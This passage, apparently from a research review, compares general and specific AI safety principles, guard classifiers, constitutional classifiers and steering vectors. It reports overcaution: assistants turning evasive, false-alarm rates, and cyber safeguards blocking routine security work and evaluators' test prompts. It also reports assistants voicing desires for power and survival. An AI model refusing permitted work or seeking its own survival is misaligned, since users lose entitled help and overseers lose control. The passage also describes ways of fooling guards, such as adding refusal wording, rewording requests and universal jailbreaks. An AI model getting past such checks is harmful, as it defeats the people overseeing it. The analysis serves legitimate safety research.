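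The results outside the five traits are more relevant to unanticipated harms. Neither set of principles mentioned ordinary harmful answers, such as toxic remarks or advice on breaking the law. Preference models based on the general principles recognized such answers better than those based on the specific principles. The largest general-principles model, trained on a broad set of questions, even beat one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

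An assistant trained on principles against ordinary harms still tended to express desires for power and survival, while assistants trained on the general principle consistently said they had no interest in either. Here too, the general principle covered something that the specific principles had left out.

Among preference models with 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, the general principle worked well on the traits only at the largest size, although smaller models recognized ordinary harm fairly well. Current models are much more capable, so this limit probably matters less now. When the researchers left out data on helpfulness, the assistant became evasive as training went on, much as other general safeguards over-refuse. The final stage of training also included many ordinary harmful requests, so the assistant had practiced on the relevant topics even though no principle named them. The trait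 tests measured what the assistant said about itself, which may differ from what it would do.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal interpretation, argues that a model given a broad principle such as "good for humanity" has to fill in its meaning from training data. The model may favor the perspectives most common in that data, and developers may have trouble seeing this before release. A broad principle can cover an unforeseen harm only because the model fills in the details, which also means that nobody has checked its interpretation for that harm.

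Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and Kundu and colleagues concluded that both general and detailed principles are useful. Later work has used both. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes "Do what is best for humanity" as a one-rule baseline for robots. *C3AI* (2025) selected 15 of 58 principles from Anthropic for training a model. The 15 include broad principles about putting humanity first and narrower ones about cultural sensitivity.

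### How a classifier can miss new harms without warning

A guard classifier, like the probes in earlier sections, may rely on a surface cue in its training data. When a new harm lacks the cue, the classifier labels it safe, and nothing alerts the developer to the mistake.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal language is such a cue in the data behind several guard classifiers. Developers often collect harmless answers to harmful prompts from models that refuse, and harmful answers from models that don't. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmless". A guard can do well on this data by treating refusal language as proof of safety, without judging the rest of the response.

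Adding refusal wording to harmful responses, without changing the harmful content, changed the verdict of the guard trained on WildGuardMix from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of them. Adding unrelated sentences changed it for only 0.7%. Guards trained on more varied safe answers, which included explanations of the danger and offers of other help, changed their verdicts for about 5%, close to the effect of unrelated sentences. Switching off a small number of components in the affected guards removed most of the problem and barely changed their normal performance.

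That repair was possible because Feng and colleagues knew which cue to look for. Fomin looked for unknown ones. Of his datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that could recognize the dataset would also know the answer. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. To find the features that relied on this, he removed each dataset from training in turn and calculated

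r = min over datasets i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

where w is the weight that the probe gives a feature after training on all the data, and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i. If a feature has a weight of 2 normally and 0.2 without a collection of company emails, its r is 0.1, which suggests that it mostly detects those emails. A genuine sign of malice should have an r close to 1. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts.

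Ordinary testing didn't reveal how much worse the probe for Llama 3.1 8B did on datasets missing from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.996 when the training data included some prompts from every dataset, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out entirely. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap. Results also vary greatly between datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) left out 29 datasets in turn and found that which dataset was left out affected accuracy more than the design of the probe did.

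Finished products have similar blind spots. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 400 categories of risk from over 150 policy documents, including laws, professional rules and company policies. It tests 19 guard models on examples from eight fields. The table shows F1 for five of them.

| Guard | Social media messages | EU privacy law | Finance | Legal practice | Cybersecurity |
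|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 |

Somebody had already written down all these risks, so strictly speaking they were anticipated, but many were missing from a particular guard's list. Microsoft's filter has four categories and none is about finance, so a score of zero on finance doesn't mean it malfunctioned. But an operator who sees "safe" can't tell whether the filter judged the content harmless or has no category for it. Kang and colleagues also found that guards tend to miss harm more often than they raise false alarms.

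The two versions of Llama Guard show that an update can make a model worse at covering some harms. The newer version did better on social media messages, but its score on privacy law fell from 64.4 to 6.0. The Granite Guardian results show that a small model can cover a broad range of harms, at least those that appear in existing rules.

### Flagging what a safeguard doesn't recognize

A safeguard could also look for unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they seem harmful. In the toy model from the first section, the average activation was (1, 1) for harmless prompts, (3, 2) for malware and (3, 0) for hate speech. Suppose a new kind of harm appears at (1, 4). A probe that fires when the first number exceeds 2 would label it safe. A distance check would flag it because it lies 2.8 from the nearest known average, and could send it to a human reviewer. But a harmless request on an unusual subject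 might appear at the same point, and the check would flag that too.

A related approach uses the guard's own confidence and passes uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. It works only if confidence reflects accuracy, and Pham and colleagues found that this often fails on unfamiliar formats. Every public guard they tested had an average gap of more than 30 points between confidence and accuracy on at least one benchmark. During training, they therefore compared the guard's confidence c in its verdict on one version of a case with r, the average probability it gave the correct label on other versions of that case. The penalty was

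0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

so overconfidence cost twice as much as underconfidence. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.60, the penalty is 0.018. With the two values swapped, it is 0.009.

They then chose a confidence threshold that let the guard decide at least 80% of cases in their development data, and applied it to the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | F1 on all cases | Share the guard decided itself | F1 on those cases |
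|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 66.40 | 73.26% | 74.95 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 78.35% | 67.20 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.92% | 82.26 |

Without the penalty, a threshold chosen in the same way let the guard decide only 34% to 42% of cases, which would have left most of them to reviewers. With the penalty, passing about a quarter of cases to reviewers helped noticeably on two benchmarks but very little on PolicyGuardBench, where the guard evidently made many of its errors with high confidence. An unforeseen harm may well cause the same kind of error, because a guard that relies on a surface cue can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

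False alarms are a drawback of all these methods, and the rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resembled its training data, but 21% of those in a harder set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on XSTest and used at their default threshold would block about a third of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in another benchmark.

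A monitor can miss harmful requests because its threshold is wrong, even when it can still tell them from harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reworded harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 had flagged. With one style of rewording, the guard flagged only 11% of the new versions. Its ranking of requests by harmfulness hardly changed, but its threshold no longer fit the reworded requests.

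Because new harms are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests involve an unfamiliar harm, and that a detector matches Bosco and Srinivasan's better result, catching 74.2% of those requests while flagging 5% of harmless ones. It would catch 74 harmful requests and flag 4,995 harmless ones, so about one flag in 68 would be correct. Refusing every flagged request would annoy many users for little benefit. Sending flagged requests to a second, more careful check is more practical, if that check can recognize unfamiliar harms.

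A developer whose product has one narrow purpose can prevent many unanticipated harms by listing what is allowed, as Lee and colleagues did when they made a model refuse everything outside one permitted subject. This approach needs no list of harms, but the model also refuses every harmless request on other subjects. It also doesn't prevent new harms within the permitted subject.

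## Why do deployed classifiers target a few severe harms?

Every classifier blocks some harmless requests, and developers accept this most readily when one failure could help somebody kill many people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed its first constitutional classifiers at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its newest models also have classifiers for hacking. Computing cost was another reason to cover only a few subjects, but Anthropic had largely removed that cost by January 2026. False alarms still limit how many subjects a developer can cover.

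### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these safeguards. The researchers start with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow in one domain. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the allowed topics, the classifier would refuse too many harmless requests.

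A language model not trained to refuse requests then writes questions for each category, with both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expand this set by translating and rewording the examples and by applying known types of jailbreak. They add harmless material from contractors and train language models to classify the combined set.

The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

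Sharma and colleagues focused on weapons because they worried that people without expertise might use a model to complete a long technical process. Such a person needs detailed, correct answers at nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The researchers therefore concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get past the safeguards on most questions in a domain.

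### Results of the first version

Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. None got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

An improved version of the classifiers, with a constitution about chemical weapons only, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute use by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the website NeuronFeed notes that it wasn't statistically significant.

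The 3,000 hours of human testing and the 95% figure therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that testers in a bug bounty program, which pays people to report weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

Even a classifier that lets some attacks through can do more against weapons than against hate speech. According to the same post, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against the first version. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would get at least one answer with a probability of

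1 − 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89

An attacker needs only one answer to produce a hateful article. If a weapon required ten separate answers, 50 attempts at each would yield all ten only about a third of the time, and 500 attempts are easier to notice than 50. Universal jailbreaks are so serious because they make the attempts no longer independent, so an attacker who gets one answer can probably get the rest.

### A cheaper second version

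*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) presented a successor system whose classifier reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless by itself. This made the system harder to fool but increased the compute needed for checking by 50%.

To lower the cost, the researchers added a cheap first check that covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. The first check doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. In the final design, it is a linear probe on the model's own activations. During training, the probe's score at token t is an average over the last 16 tokens,

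z̄(t) = (1/16) Σ (w·a(t−k) + b) for k = 0 to 15

where a(t) contains the activations from every layer, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. Averaging prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm. The training also gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that later turns harmful.

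The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the successive designs. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

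| Design | Computing cost of checking (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then the full one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then both together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

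The clearest gain is in computing cost. Refusals fell by only about a third in the table, which measures all four designs in the same study, and the two middle designs refused less than the final one. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025.

The improvement in security is less certain than the rates suggest. Testers found one serious jailbreak of the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no universal jailbreak, but testers in the bounty program also found none for the previous design, and experts outside the program did.

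### The cost of ten classifiers

Suppose a developer had wanted separate classifiers for ten domains in 2025. At the published figures, the total would have been

10 × 0.38 = 3.8 percentage points more refusals

10 × 23.7% = 237% more computing

so checking the answers would have cost more than twice as much as producing them. The figure for refusals is an upper limit, since several classifiers might flag the same harmless request.

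A cheap first stage changes the computing total. If c is the cost of the first check, e the share of traffic it passes on, and C the cost of running the full classifier on everything, then

extra computing = c + e·C

The table applies this formula with C fixed at 23.7%. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the full one and passes on about 10% of traffic, and the probe uses almost no compute.

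| First check | Extra computing, one domain | Extra computing, ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 237% |
| Small classifier | 10.3% | 103% |
| Probe | 1.3% | 13% |

These estimates are rough, but the figure for one probe is close to the figure of about 1% that Anthropic reports for its own system. Ten probes need little more compute than one because they all use the same activations. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

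A developer can also avoid training a separate classifier for each harm by writing one constitution for several domains, as Anthropic did for four kinds of weapons, or by using a guard model that takes its policy as input at run time.

False alarms don't fall as much as the computing required. At the 2026 rate of 0.05% per classifier, ten classifiers could together refuse up to 0.5% of requests.

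### Why rare harms need a severe threat

The number of harmless requests that a classifier refuses for each harmful one it catches is

f(1 − p) / (t·p)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests it refuses. The table assumes that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests. The frequencies in the first column are only illustrations.

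| Harmful requests per million | Harmless refusals per catch, f = 0.38% | Harmless refusals per catch, f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 53 |
| 100 | 40 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

For a harm as rare as the one in the first row, nearly every refusal is a mistake, even with the better classifier. Most people would accept 53 mistaken refusals to stop one request for help with a nerve agent, but not to stop one insult.

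The same arithmetic supports using classifiers for milder harms if those harms are common. In the last row, the classifier makes about 20 correct refusals for each mistaken one. However, a classifier for hate speech or self-harm probably couldn't keep its false alarm rate at 0.05%. People write about prejudice and despair in everyday words, whereas requests about weapons production contain distinctive technical terms. People also often disagree about what is unsafe.

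### Which subjects have their own classifiers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers for three areas. The table summarizes them from Anthropic's launch announcement.

| Area | What the classifiers cover | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and other steps of an attack | The model makes attacks easier and cheaper |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on either subject, at launch | The model could help well-resourced groups with dangerous research |
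| Distillation | Large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one | Others could release those abilities without safeguards |

The distillation classifier also protects Anthropic's business, so the company does not choose subjects for severity alone. A later Anthropic help page lists a fourth type, for the development of advanced language models.

The main criterion is *uplift*, meaning help that a malicious user couldn't get elsewhere. Coverage differs between models because their uplift differs. According to the same help page, Claude Opus 5 passes risky hacking requests to an older model but answers biology questions itself, under safeguards like the older model's, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Uplift also changes as other models improve. In a document on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it aims to block the discovery of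 software flaws only if other widely available models couldn't find them. Hate speech and ordinary insults rank low on uplift, since people can write them without help.

None of the announced areas covers hate speech, self-harm or harassment. Anthropic presumably relies mostly on its other safeguards to prevent these harms, which include safety training for the model, limits on who gets access, and monitoring after the fact.

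OpenAI has used a similar design for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2025 system, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and, if so, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it for harm. Not all deployed classifiers concentrate on catastrophic harms. Google's adjustable filters for Gemini developers and Microsoft's Azure filter cover broader categories, such as dangerous or violent content, for businesses that want to set their own limits.

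### Passing requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of a refusal. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

This makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the developer can accept more of them. The 5% reflects a deliberately broad classifier, though it isn't directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate because one session can contain many requests. Anthropic expected to narrow the classifier after launch and preferred that to delaying the model.

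Separate classifiers also let Anthropic lift one restriction at a time. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and approved network defenders use it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. One jailbreak technique later prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block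 a new one.

### Legitimate work in dangerous subjects

An average false-alarm rate doesn't show which users are refused by mistake. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all mistaken refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those requests were wrongly refused. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

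The subject matter makes some of these mistakes hard to avoid. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A drug company or a poisoner could ask for help with similar work, and the poisoner could describe it as ordinary research.

Anthropic responded mainly by rewriting the constitution. With expert advice, its researchers described harmless uses of biology in much more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional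 biology research, and offers vetted researchers separate access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, with safeguards on the public model and access to the other by application.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- *High-risk dual uses*, such as testing a network by breaking into it, are everyday work for security professionals but look the same as an attack.
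- *Low-risk dual uses*, such as scanning public systems, mostly help defenders.
- *Benign uses* include fixing known flaws and analyzing logs.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large part of the third as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, and Anthropic warns users on a help page to expect frequent switches to a weaker model even for routine security work.

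The safeguards also make the model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

### Severe harms outside the list

A classifier that covers only a few subjects misses severe harms outside them. Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware, or the theft of cryptocurrency. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. Fraud can ruin many people without any single request looking catastrophic, so a list of targeted harms based on the worst possible outcome of one request will tend to omit it.

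A list can also become too narrow within a type of harm it already covers, as models become more capable. Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because its newer models could do more laboratory science. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell, and outperformed specialized protein models without being trained for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

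The developers answer that a constitution can be revised quickly and that classifiers are only one layer of protection. Another possible layer is removing weapons knowledge from the model, though this also damages legitimate science. But revising a constitution still takes time. Anthropic took several weeks to narrow the biology classifier, and it could wait because the mistakes in the meantime were false alarms. If a classifier is too narrow, users can get dangerous help until someone fixes it.

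Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a November 30 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

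## What does the geometry imply for the choice, and can the two approaches be combined?

If harms share a large part of their representation, one general vector fits all of them fairly well, including harms that nobody listed. A specific vector fits its own harm better, but it helps only if the system picks the right vector. Developers can combine the two approaches, because a safeguard's data, trigger and action can each be specific or general.

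### A small model of pooling

A simplified model can show how much a developer gives up by pooling. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. As before, each harm vector is vᵢ = g + sᵢ, the sum of a shared part and a category part. Suppose there are ten categories, every part has length 1, and all the parts are at right angles to one another. (Here g is whatever all harms have in common, including unlisted ones, so it differs slightly from the average of the ten vectors.)

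Any two category vectors then have a cosine of 0.5. The pooled vector is their average:

p = g + (s₁ + … + s₁₀)/10

p·v₁ = 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, |p| = √1.1, |v₁| = √2

cos(p, v₁) = 1.1 / (√1.1 · √2) = 0.74

For an eleventh harm, which the developer didn't list, the dot product is 1 instead of 1.1 and the cosine is 0.67. A vector built from one category has a cosine of 1 with its own harm and 0.5 with any other. Pooling therefore lowers the cosine with a listed harm by about a quarter compared with that harm's own vector, and raises the cosine with an unlisted harm by about a third.

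| Categories in the pool | Cosine with a listed harm | Cosine with an unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As the pool grows, the category parts average out and the pooled vector approaches g, the part the harms share. If they share no part, the vector pooled from the ten listed harms has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them and 0 with any other harm.

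These cosines ignore the length of the pooled vector, which matters if the developer doesn't rescale it. Take two vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, so that their cosine is −0.5. Their plain average pushes along the first one with a strength of

v₁ · (v₁ + v₂)/2 = (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25

which is a quarter of the full strength. Rescaling the average to length 1 raises this to 0.5. It can't do better, because the average is 60 degrees away from each vector.

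### Adding a router

A *router* is a classifier that picks a category vector for each request. In the ten-category model, a right choice gives a cosine of 1 and a wrong one gives 0.5. If the router is right with probability q, the average is

q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q

This exceeds the pooled vector's 0.74 when q is above about 48%. Random guessing among ten categories is right 10% of the time, so the router must be much better than chance but can still be wrong on half of all requests.

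The table repeats the calculation for other cosines between the harms, again with ten categories. The last column is the difference between a perfect router and the pooled vector.

| Cosine between any two harms | Pooled vector, listed harm | Pooled vector, unlisted harm | Router accuracy needed | Gain from a perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 43% | 0.43 |
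| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 53% | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 54% | 0.02 |

As the similarity between harms changes, the accuracy a router needs changes much less than the gain from using it. If harms are as similar as Shah and colleagues' 55 probes suggest, even a perfect router is hardly worth building, though it could be worth building if the cosine similarity between harms were 0.5.

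Unlisted harms weaken the case for the router, because it has no vector for them. The accuracy the router needs on listed harms rises from 48% to 52% if a tenth of harmful requests involve an unlisted harm, and to 83% if half do.

A router can also avoid committing to one category. Suppose it gives each category a probability pᵢ, and the safeguard steers along

u = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₁₀v₁₀

rescaled to a fixed length. If the probabilities are accurate, no other vector has a higher expected cosine with the true category. When the router has no idea, u is the pooled vector, and when the router is certain, u is a category vector. With 48% on one category and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the expected cosine is 0.79, compared with 0.74 for either pooling or picking the likeliest category.

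The steering formula in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* would allow this, although the researchers didn't test it. The blend also depends on calibrated probabilities, but Pham and colleagues found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in every public guard they tested.

### Why the real threshold differs

The 48% figure assumes that every vector has the same strength, but a developer can make the pooled vector stronger. At 1.35 times the strength, it pushes along a listed category's vector as hard as that vector would. It also pushes at right angles to the category vector, with a strength of 0.90. If this sideways push does no damage, the stronger pooled vector is as good as a perfect router. If it degrades the text or image, routing is worth more.

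Some requests also involve more than one harm, such as a hateful message that threatens violence. If the ideal correction for such a request is the average of the two category vectors, a router gains almost nothing, because either category vector has a cosine of 0.87 with that average and the pooled vector has a cosine of 0.86.

The largest difference comes from wrong choices that do damage. If P is the pooled vector's benefit and w is the benefit of a wrong choice, with 1 for a right choice, the router has to be right at least this often:

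q = (P − w) / (1 − w)

With P = 0.74, the threshold is 48% when a wrong choice still gives half the benefit of a right one, 74% when it gives no benefit, and 83% when it does half as much harm as a right choice does good.

The image-generation results of Xiang and colleagues allow an estimate with real harmful rates, assuming that wrong choices fall equally on the three mismatched categories they tested.

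| Prompts | Drop with the right category | Average drop with a wrong one | Drop with all seven pooled | Router accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 64.0 points | 1.7 points | 18.4 points | 27% |
| Violent | 46.6 points | 26.3 points | 39.2 points | 64% |

The threshold is more than twice as high for violence. The pooled keywords already suited violent prompts, so choosing helped less. A developer who wants one threshold for the whole system would need to know how often each harm occurs.

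Actual routers don't always do better than pooling all the categories. When Xiang and colleagues used the guard classifier QwenGuard to choose the category once, before generation began, 14.0% of images were harmful on the benchmark I2P and 23.3% on Unsafe Diffusion, compared with 12.7% and 15.7% for pooling. The router did better on the third benchmark, where 21.1% of images were harmful, compared with 25.2% for pooling.

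### Is a harm category like a kind of animal?

The model assumes that the shared part is at right angles to the category parts, and research on nested concepts seems to support this. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) estimates vectors in Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into kinds and subkinds. In an example from the slides for the paper, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it, just as vᵢ is g plus sᵢ.

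Their argument starts from the premise that a concept vector should change one concept and leave unrelated ones alone. Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the word names an animal. If harms worked the same way, steering along g would change how harmful a request seems, and steering from one category part to another would change only the kind of harm.

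*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the evidence. It reports the same right angles for nonsense categories filled with random objects and for untrained word vectors. It also reports that "joy" and "sadness" are nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. One cause is that Park and colleagues first rescale the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes most of them toward right angles. The other is the number of dimensions, since the cosine between two random vectors in Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space is typically within about 1/√2048, or 0.02, of zero.

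A made-up group of three words shows how the result can arise by arithmetic. Let a, b and c be word vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let m = (a + b + c)/3 stand for the group. Then

m·a = 1/3 and m·m = 1/3, so m·(a − m) = 0

The group's vector is at right angles to the refinement whether or not the group is meaningful. (The critique's example uses the sum of the three vectors, which doesn't give this right angle, but their average does.) Similarly, if g is the average of the listed harm vectors, the category parts sᵢ add up to zero, so the average of g·sᵢ is zero for any set of vectors. A right angle between the shared part and the category parts is therefore no evidence that the model has a general concept of harm.

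Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a less dismissive explanation. They accept that the hierarchy is really there in the vectors, but argue that it needs no special mechanism and that the right angles are only approximate. Words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text, and from this fact alone they derived vectors with nearly the same right angles that Park and colleagues reported.

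They also predicted that the main axes of variation would separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They confirmed this in word2vec, an older method that turns words into vectors, and in the word vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next token. Both tests used single words out of context, so they don't show how a model represents a whole harmful request.

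### One vector for each branch of harms

Harm categories may have branches as well. In OLMo, drugs, financial crime and violence were close together, while privacy violation was farther from them. This suggests a compromise between one vector for all harms and one for each category.

To see what it would gain, we add a branch part to the model, so that v = g + b + s. We assume there are two branches with five harms each, and again that every part has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

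| Vector | Listed harm | Unlisted harm in a known branch |
|---|---|---|
| All ten harms pooled | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Five harms in the right branch pooled | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Five harms in the wrong branch pooled | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The router now has to be right 73% of the time to beat full pooling. That threshold is higher than before, but choosing between two broad branches is much easier than choosing among ten categories. The branch vector also fits a new harm better than the fully pooled one does, if the harm belongs to a branch the developer already covers.

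Some concepts have no branches. Nava and Wyart describe related work in which continuous properties produce curves, so that the months of the year form a circle and cities form a map. Averaging twelve points spaced evenly around a circle gives its center, so a pooled vector would lose what distinguishes the months. If a model represented some aspect of harm this way, such as the victim's age, neither a pooled vector nor a few category vectors would capture it well.

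### Alignment of vectors is not behavior

The model scores vectors by their cosines, but a developer cares about what the AI system does. Joad and colleagues' refusal vectors had quite different directions but nearly the same effect on whether a model refused. For refusal, then, a wrong choice by the router may make almost no difference to the system's behavior, and there is little reason to have a router.

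A vector can also change behavior without pointing toward safety, as random vectors did in some image generators. A random vector has a cosine of about zero with any harm vector, so under the model above it would have no benefit.

The opposite problem is a vector that describes a category well but doesn't control the output. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested this with ordinary facts, such as which country a city belongs to. They compared two kinds of concept vector in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the average activation for everything in a category, and the other came from a linear approximation of how the model computes its answer.

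Each vector had to identify the category of a new item and change the model's answer. For example, the researchers subtracted the vector for France from the activation for "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether this raised the probability the model gave to Germany.

| Domain | Averaged vector: category identified | Averaged vector: answer changed | Computed vector: category identified | Computed vector: answer changed |
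|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 41% | 42% | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 5% | 52% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 10% | 89% | 65% |
| Organizations | 35% | 7% | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 18% | 72% | 57% |

Averages did worse at both tasks, and outside geography they rarely changed the answer. Subtracting one average from another is close to a difference in means, the usual method for safety vectors. Experiments with such vectors may therefore underestimate how well both general and specific steering can work. Li and Kasneci's results also suggest this, since a direction they found by search preserved refusal far better than one taken from averages.

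Sakata and colleagues then used vectors from one domain in another. The vectors still identified categories fairly well for many pairs of domains, but they changed the answer much less often, and for some pairs almost never. The information that controlled the answer lay in a different subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions for each domain. If harms behave like these domains, a detector can be general, but an intervention that changes the content has to be specific to each harm. However, places and people differ from each other far more than malware and fraud do, so the contrast between harms may be weaker.

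### Specific triggers with a general refusal

Conditional activation steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, can pair specific triggers with a general refusal. A developer covers several categories by joining their conditions with "or":

f = 1 if match(adult content) > θ₁ or match(stereotypes) > θ₂, and 0 otherwise

Here "match" is the similarity to a condition vector, and each condition has its own threshold θ. Every condition triggers the same refusal vector, so the categories can't dilute each other as they do in a pooled vector. Once a condition is met, the refusal vector stays on for the rest of the answer.

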